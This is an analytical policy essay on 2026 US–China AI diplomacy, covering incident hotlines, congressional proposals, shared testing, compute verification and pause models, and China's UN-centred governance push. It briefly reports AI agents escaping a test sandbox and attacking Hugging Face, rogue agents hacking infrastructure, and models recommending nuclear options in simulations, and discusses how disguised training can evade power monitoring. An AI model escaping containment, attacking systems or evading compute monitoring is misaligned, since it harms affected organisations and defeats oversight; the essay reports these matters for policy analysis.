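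Both could be right. Chinese officials may worry more about runaway AI than they did in 2024 and still prefer to handle it at home until their companies have caught up. McGuire's remark that China is close enough to believe it can catch up is consistent with this. In that case, Beijing would not accept wider rules, but Washington would lose little by proposing them.

The leading American companies have begun to slow down on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, while warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's work, and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". China gave nothing in return for any lead the companies gave up. An agreement would at least let Washington ask for something. Trump, who spent much of September calling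 the fears about AI a "hoax", would answer that the companies should not have slowed down at all.

### How much safety a channel provides

The remaining argument is that a narrow channel would provide most of the safety benefit with few drawbacks. Whether people accept this depends on which danger they consider greatest.

| Danger | What an incident channel can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
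| One government mistakes a runaway agent for an attack | Explain the event before leaders respond | Help if nobody answers |
| Agents break into systems abroad | Help the victim repair the damage | Make developers notice sooner |
| Criminals use a model to develop a biological weapon | Warn the other country once someone discovers the plot | Stop a company from releasing a model that can help them |
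| A laboratory loses control of a very capable model | Give other countries time to protect their networks | Stop the laboratory from building the model |

An incident channel addresses most of the danger of war by misunderstanding, which may be the most urgent danger between two nuclear powers that distrust each other. It does much less about the other dangers, because officials use it only after something has gone wrong. People who mainly fear such a war can reasonably be content with a channel, but those who mainly fear the models need something that works before release, and testing is the obvious candidate. Their disagreement is about AI, so it would remain even if Washington trusted Beijing completely.

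A hotline would also take more money and effort than the argument suggests. Greer pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call. Mehta thought a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Triolo expected it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from the existing safety institutes. Each government would have to pay these people and give them enough authority to get answers from companies.

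Once such staff exist, it will be hard for them to discuss only incidents. If an agent escapes from a test, the useful questions are how the developer ran the test and whether other developers run theirs the same way. Officials who may not ask those questions can exchange facts about an accident but cannot help prevent the next one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would even reverse the usual order and start with a broader subject than incidents. He says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Unlike an incident channel, that conversation needs no notification threshold, duty officers or promise to disclose anything.

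These objections do not defeat a more modest case for a narrow agenda. Few officials in either capital are likely to understand both AI and diplomacy, and every additional technical subject would compete for their time. The two governments have also yet to publish even the basic details of the channel. A statement by the leaders about human control over weapons takes almost none of these specialists' time, but a programme for comparing tests would take a great deal. An American negotiator could sensibly ask for the channel to open before that programme begins, without ruling the programme out.

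## Proposals for shared rules between the two countries

Nearly everyone who wants the talks to go beyond incidents also wants the incident channel, but they disagree about what should follow it. Some want officials to compare how the two countries test their models. Others want the governments to make commitments to each other, and a few want both countries to temporarily stop building more powerful models. The more a government gives up by keeping a commitment, the more the other government needs a way to check that it is being kept. Few of the politicians who ask for rules have explained how such checks would work.

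### What members of Congress have asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. They wanted a "focused and practical" dialogue that would reduce miscalculation and deal with dangers neither country can manage alone. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) sets out four aims:

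- a standing crisis channel, which the governments would also use to report anomalous events
- action against the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese AI researchers
- shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety

The last aim is broader than "focused and practical" suggests, because a government that accepts a red line promises not to do something and has to hold its own companies to that promise. Meeks and the other signers did not say in their announcement where the lines should be.

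Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, sought less from Beijing in a six-point framework published on 7 October, which mostly concerns American law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety requirements for models capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would examine those models before release. Cantwell also proposed a secure line with China modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. She wanted to develop common safety standards with allies and coordinate export controls that keep the most advanced American technology from adversaries, IANS reported.

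Two weeks earlier, on 23 September, Cantwell had signed a letter that asked for much more. In it, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. They wanted the two leaders to discuss standards for developing and testing models, monitoring of those models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever they agreed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Cantwell's two positions are compatible if the allied standards come first and the agreement with China later. The senators also did not want domestic safeguards to wait for Beijing, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

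The senators also wanted an agreement that would slow the development of the most advanced systems and potentially impose a mutual pause, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a POLITICO report. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reported that on 13 September he called for a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Both Sanders and the 17 senators cited the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The senators drew the more useful lesson from them, that the two rivals negotiated both limits and ways to check compliance with them.

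No Republican signed either letter. James Lankford came closest to the letters' position among Republicans, hoping the talks would settle "parameters" but not saying what these should cover. He told Semafor that the United States and China are the two innovators in AI, and that China will face threats to its culture just as Americans will. Andy Kim supported talks on diplomatic grounds, saying the two most powerful countries need "some baseline relationship". That reasoning would justify a dialogue even if it never produced a rule.

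Two days after the November elections, James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat from Virginia, called for "permanent, serious" talks with China on AI (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). He argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do". A good channel for communicating about such incidents would meet part of his concern, but it would not prevent the hacking by itself.

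### Pacing, pressure or parallel work

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed a way to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing to one. It uses the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. The term comes from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The employees urged Washington to back international efforts to pace AI development that AI systems themselves increasingly carry out, but did not say how.

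The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September talks produce an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration in favour of publishing safety research, and a statement by the two presidents. The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that urged the two sides to distinguish such threats from technological competition. The think tank wanted a narrow definition that officials could widen later. Agreeing on a definition would commit both governments to a view about when slowing down was justified, though it would not itself slow any laboratory.

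The proposal on safety research is unusual because the think tank thought the United States might gain from it even if China did not reciprocate. If Chinese developers built American safety techniques into the models they give away, everyone who used those models would be safer. The United States would not need to verify China's compliance if it gained either way. But the think tank probably underrates the commercial value of this research, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Companies would need to decide whether each paper counts as safety research.

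The September summit produced the emergency line on paper, but no definition of a threat and no joint statement about losing control. On 8 September, Bessent had already dismissed a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress noted that his objection depends on what China would do, so a Chinese offer might change his mind.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argued before the May summit in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not accept real limits while it believed it could catch up. He put the American lead at eight months. He thought tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing would then welcome an agreement that placed even modest limits on American models. Beijing would also be more likely to comply, he argued, because it would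 fear that better American models would catch it cheating. Until then, he wanted a dialogue only on safety.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of Brookings objected to McGuire's proposal, which they took to be something like an arms control negotiation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they proposed that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly to share research and methods, without either side giving something up in return. Each country would adopt the safety measures it thought sensible, whatever the other did. They called this approach "parallel", a term they borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Red lines and limits on release might come eventually, once the two sides trusted each other more.

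The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. McGuire wrote that Trump should not make an agreement his goal in Beijing. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he wanted export controls off the agenda. They disagree about the long-term purpose of the talks, and each long-term plan has a weakness.

McGuire's plan depends on Washington accepting limits when it is furthest ahead and has the least reason to. In September, Trump was unwilling to slow down even with the present lead. Pressure could also make Beijing more suspicious of arms control. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists already describe it as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

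Parallel work avoids that problem, but it only produces safety measures that each country would have accepted anyway. A company that would lose customers by delaying a model for more tests will not be much influenced by Chinese regulators recommending them. A shared rule could change its decision, because the company would know that its foreign competitors faced the same delay.

### Testing practice, between talk and rules

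Comparing tests is the most widely supported proposal. Bessent expects it, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend it, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment would begin with it. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer thought it had become possible because Chinese researchers now do similar work. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's.

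Singer suggested that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the groups of people who try to make a model misbehave before its release. He opposed sharing the prompts that extract sensitive data from a model, or the specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander listed three risks to test for: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. They also suggested discussing how to keep a model inside a safe environment during tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from such an environment in July.

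An exchange can turn into a rule by small steps. In the case of dangerous viruses, officials might go through these stages:

1. Each government describes how developers in its country test whether a model could help someone make one.
2. The two governments agree on a common test, so that the results are comparable.
3. They agree that no company may release a model that fails the test.

Verification matters little at the first stage, when each government has promised only a description and can stop whenever it likes. A false description does limited harm because the other side has not held anything back because of it. Verification matters a great deal at the third stage, when a false result would leave one country's companies waiting while the other's sold their models.

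In the second stage, the two countries would develop shared standards, even without a signed agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "nonbinding safety guidelines", which belong in this stage. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorsed his plan, which also includes official channels and limited sharing of information about incidents. A common test would be useful even if the governments never reached the third stage, because engineers could see whether a model that one country considers safe worries the other. The governments also cannot write a rule about passing a test until they agree on what a good test is.

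Still, officials can exchange testing practices only if they know how their own companies test. Washington's framework for testing advanced models is voluntary, and the administration has not published it. The Center for American Progress called it a "secret, de facto licensing system" and noted that it exempts Chinese open models. American officials would have to describe to Beijing a framework they have not explained to Congress. China has testing and registration requirements for some AI applications, but the 17 senators were unsure how consistently its officials apply them.

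### What each side could check

On Fox News in September, David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, argued against shared rules. Washington could check what Moscow did during the Cold War, but with China and AI, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, also said that any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify.

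Sacks is right that no verification system exists. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September agreements have no means of verification or enforcement. But the claim that nobody could build such a system is too broad, because some promises are harder to verify than others.

Most researchers propose checking computer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divided the work into three tasks: make sure monitored chips follow the rules, make sure new chips enter the monitoring system, and find existing chips that are hidden. They expected the first two to be technically feasible and the third to become impossible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

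New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register nearly every new chip. But most of these companies are outside the United States and China, so the two governments could not set up the registry on their own. Beijing would also have to accept records from a factory in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, not these questions.

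Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Epoch AI also located data centres that house about 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and inspectors would find more.

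Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones start to look like any other building. Developers are also learning to train one model across several small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a problem for inspections too. A country could combine several sites of 5,000 H100s, each using about 5 megawatts, without building anything that satellites reliably detect.

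*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. It cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would have about ten times as much computing power after five years but look much the same from above.

Once a site is known, inspectors would also need to determine what its chips are doing. Nuclear materials leave physical traces, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. A computation does affect the power supply while it runs, however. When chips train a model together, they work in repeated steps, and their electricity use rises and falls with those steps, a pattern that answering users' questions does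 not produce.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could detect training disguised as ordinary use. The method caught most of the disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven, but using it at a declared site would take 93 percent more computing power to train an equally good model. The result applies to training in which the chips work in step, and the method requires permission to install the meter.

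Pre-release tests are harder to check than training. An observer could watch a test, but would learn secrets about the model and would not know whether the company later released a different version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a partial solution, a tamper-proof unit on the chip that could confirm a test's result without revealing the model, but the unit is unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared 20 chip-based mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need, such as meters on the chip and proof of how a company trained a model, are still in research and development.

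Limits on research would be even harder to check, because a better training method can start as an idea in one engineer's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check such limits, and warns that such work could also show people how to evade them.

| Promise | What the other country could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all large computing sites | Satellite images, power use, supplier records | Small sites, and chips with unknown owners |
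| Use declared chips only for agreed purposes | Power readings, if inspectors may install meters | Carefully disguised training, at nearly double the cost |
| Test models before release | Published reports, or observers at the test | Whether the company releases the model it tested |
| Keep people in charge of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing from outside | Any secret change in procedure |

Some proposals would reduce the need for trust by letting each country check the other's compliance itself. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies for verification, alongside a joint technical body. The draft borrows a clause from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and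 sensors. This kind of monitoring would work best for large sites. For everything else, each government would have to admit the other's inspectors, and inspections that prove compliance can also expose what a country most wants to protect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who think this is a main reason arms control is rare.

### The easy end: nuclear weapons

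The 2024 Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule. Both governments accepted it even though nobody can verify compliance. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each government already thought it unwise to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so its restraint did not depend on the other's. They say the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce the commitment.

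A promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control needs no inspectors as long as neither side sees much to gain by breaking it. If Washington learned that Beijing had secretly handed that decision to a machine, it would be alarmed but would hardly want to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander hope further understandings could follow this model. McGuire thinks the nuclear decision is "likely a class of one", because both countries want the advantages of AI in every other military field. Bessent's November account of an agreement on human involvement in major military operations would count against McGuire's view, but neither government has put the agreement in writing.

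The Lima promise is easy to keep partly because it covers so little. War on the Rocks describes a false AI-generated intelligence report that almost caused a war between the United States and China this spring, during the American military operation against Iran. It also cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A president who acted on such a report or recommendation would still be making the decision, so the promise would not be broken. A rule about AI in early warning would do more to prevent such mistakes, but each side would have to discuss systems it keeps secret.

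### The hard end: a pause

Under a pause on training, unlike under the Lima promise, a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead, and the country that kept its word would suffer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a milder version, a joint "speed limit" on AI progress, but thought even that would be very difficult. In an AFP report that The Straits Times published in November, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

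The most detailed plan for a pause is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would stop frontier development in 2035, when models matched the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and developers would train models only in audited data centres.

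Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to estimate how long such a pause could last. One country starts six months behind the other and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, that help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This is relevant to the complaint that stopping would hand the American lead to China. But Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and derived the 81 percent from it, so the model does not show that Chinese laboratories depend on American ones to that extent.

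When both countries pause AI development, the follower could still advance in secret, and the leader needs time to notice and restart its own work. The time available shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. A secret project that would take 12 months to reach the frontier at the start of the pause would take less than six months two years later. Each government then has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually, monitoring costs one government more than the pause is worth to it, and that government no longer has a reason to cooperate.

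| Assumption | How long the pause remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do matching safety research, with verification | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never is |
| Length of the pause in Plan A | 60 months |

None of these versions lasts as long as Plan A requires, though Gan leaves open whether better terms could. The figures are illustrative, since Gan assumed what each country would gain and took from the AI Futures Project a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development went ahead at full speed. Someone who puts that danger much lower would see less to gain from a pause, and so less reason to pay for monitoring. The calculation includes the money spent on monitoring but not the risk of letting foreign inspectors into a country's data centres. Gan also found that even when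 a pause is worthwhile for both countries, an outcome in which both keep racing is just as stable, so someone would still have to persuade them to stop.

Verification methods that work when a pause begins may not be good enough two years later, and this probably matters more than the exact number of months. A power meter that detects cheating at a declared site within a day would help a great deal, but a hidden site would remain the main danger, and the time it needs to succeed would shrink each year. The two countries could slow this trend by also limiting new chips. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production, but a cap would also restrict the ordinary AI services that both economies want.

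Gan's model partly supports McGuire, because it finds that a pause is harder to police when the two countries are closer. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A wider American lead would therefore give Washington more time to respond to cheating. It would not by itself give Beijing a reason to sign, because a pause would keep China in second place.

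A pause could also end with one country withdrawing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their strategic nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest precedent. When Russia suspended its part in New START, a successor to that treaty, it accused the United States of not complying. If one country left an AI pause in the same way, both would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and so at a faster pace.

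## China's position and the case for global governance

Bessent had predicted that China would not pause, and its government soon proved him right. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

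Chinese officials have promoted "global AI governance" since 2023. Besides limits on dangerous models, they want all countries to help write the rules, mainly at the United Nations, and they want poorer countries to have the technology. The Trump administration rejects any global scheme, so the two governments disagree about where their AI talks should lead.

### The Chinese programme

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a month before he met Biden at Woodside. Its text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) contains safety proposals that most Western governments could sign. It proposes that governments test and grade AI systems by risk, that developers keep them traceable and under human control, and that major powers be prudent with military AI.

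The ministry gave at least as much space to fairness between countries. It said every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also said no one should form "exclusive groups" to hold others back, or disrupt the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The ministry did not name the United States, but Washington had tightened its chip controls that same week.

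The initiative ends with support for UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The ministry did not say what powers the institution should have. It favoured consensus and respect for national differences, which would presumably let any government, including China's, refuse a rule it disliked.

In July 2025, Beijing turned these principles into a list of tasks, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published in full. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and most of the others cover topics such as data centres, energy, data sets and public services. The safety point includes sharing information about AI risks and threats and developing emergency responses. Beijing therefore publicly supported exchanging warnings 14 months before the Washington summit, though among all countries rather than only with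 the United States. Another point suggests platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments, which would require something close to a common test.

The programme's main institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China first proposed it in 2025, and Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that November that it could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will "promote" cooperation and governance. That is a weaker role than setting rules, and the ministry's summary does not mention any power to bind members.

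Outside Africa and Asia, the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The United States did not join.

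In his keynote speech the day after the signing (full Chinese text, 2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years. He also offered application centres for regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These promises are modest, with the training places coming to about eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries.

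### Why safety comes with access

There is a serious argument for joining the two, because a government without engineers or computing power cannot test a model or trace an intrusion, and can do little with a warning. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai lists weak infrastructure, high costs and limited capacity to govern among the constraints developing countries face, and treats affordable technology and the foundations of safety governance as parts of one problem. Even Australia, which has its own AI Safety Institute, was slow to deal with the Medicare breach, and few poorer countries have a similar body.

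The link also serves Chinese interests. Chinese developers give many of their models away, so wider access to open models means more users for them. The language of equal rights also gives Beijing a principled objection to American export controls. In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, in the words of ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), and warned against a "new historical injustice". Americans who remember the 2024 Geneva talks will hear this as another complaint about chips. They are probably right, but that does not make the argument about poorer countries wrong.

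China's position also helps explain the reaction to Amodei. He asked for independent safety evaluators inside companies and more international cooperation, which both fit the Chinese texts fairly well. But he also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten chip controls on China. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" that could be used to hold China back.

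Guo was more measured the next day. He said that China took the risks seriously, that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against AI getting out of control, and that Chinese authorities had just published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports him saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. In July, Xi had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Beijing wants to regulate AI while continuing to build it. The Trump administration also opposes slowing down, but it wants to protect the US lead, while Beijing wants to catch up.

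### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to write a yearly assessment of AI's risks and effects. It is partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of its co-chairs. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments and others.

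Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes how Guterres launched the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. The General Assembly had scheduled the dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. China also founded WAICO in July 2026.

China has supported both bodies from the start. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma called the resolution that created them a significant step forward. At the same meeting, he asked that all countries take an equal part in the decisions and the benefits, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

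The United States had let the resolution pass but later opposed the panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate argued that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

The panel only writes reports, and the dialogue cannot bind its participants. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. A stronger criticism is that a yearly report will struggle to keep up with models that companies replace every few months. The panel could still settle questions that change more slowly, such as how to define an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing also need to agree on.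 At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

### The American refusal

At the Security Council meeting, which France had called, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for ...". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". Trump had used almost the same words in the General Assembly the day before, and Kratsios had said much the same at the Council a year earlier and at an AI summit in New Delhi in February.

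"You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. But governments do regulate things they only partly understand, such as new medicines, usually by requiring tests first. And if lack of understanding is the obstacle, it is odd to vote against a panel of scientists, which could help reduce it.

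In New Delhi he gave a reason that should worry supporters of global rules more. According to an AFP report carried by the Greek site Flash, he argued that a policy centred on safety and speculative risks holds back competition, strengthens the dominant companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He also feared that governments would use such controls for tyranny. Large companies do cope with complicated rules more easily than small ones. His argument is aimed at the countries China is courting with training places, and he offers them access to the AI economy without a Chinese organisation.

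Another argument for national control is democratic accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios said, and he advised other governments to do the same. But national laws stop at the border. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objected in 2025 that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad had started with AI's help. It is also awkward for this argument that Trump sees little need for new AI laws at home. In September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

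Trump repeated the refusal in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI ...". News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. He gave little argument beyond not wanting to destroy its potential, a point Interfax-Ukraine reported more fully. The next day in Washington, he promised joint guardrails with China. The two statements are compatible if Trump accepts rules agreed with Xi and rejects rules from anyone else.

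The administration does cooperate with countries it chooses. In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit and urged partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies against certain security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

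In November, a reporter in Beijing asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian (2026). The ministry had used nearly the same phrase in 2023.

Kratsios also told the Security Council that dialogue "in this forum and in others cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He did not name the talks with China, but they would be among those other forums. Chinese officials want dialogue to move in that direction. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's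 top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

### Guterres, Burnham and the case for a wider answer

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been the most persistent advocate of global rules. He attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said of AI, "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That objection applies to talks between two powers as well as to Silicon Valley companies. Guterres will soon leave office after ten years, and someone else will have to take up the cause. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, think the choice of his successor is critical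 for that reason.

Some Americans also want a wider approach. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has called for a global solution, contrary to the president's position. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A narrow global agreement could be easier to reach than a broad one between two rivals.

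British prime minister Andy Burnham has the most definite plan. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
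- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

In his speech to the General Assembly, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". He recalled that in the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups had drawn up principles that each country then put into effect itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). This method partly addresses Kratsios's objection, because national legislatures would still make the law. The G20 also has an advantage over other groups because both the United States and China belong to it. So do Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, all founders of WAICO.

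Britain can offer expertise through its AI Security Institute, whose budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year its American counterpart gets. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. But Beijing may doubt that Britain is an impartial broker. On the day of the speech, Burnham also announced a military AI partnership with the US Department of War, The Business Times reported in *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The same article mentions reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. If an American company can turn away a close ally's testers, voluntary cooperation will not be enough for the third guardrail.

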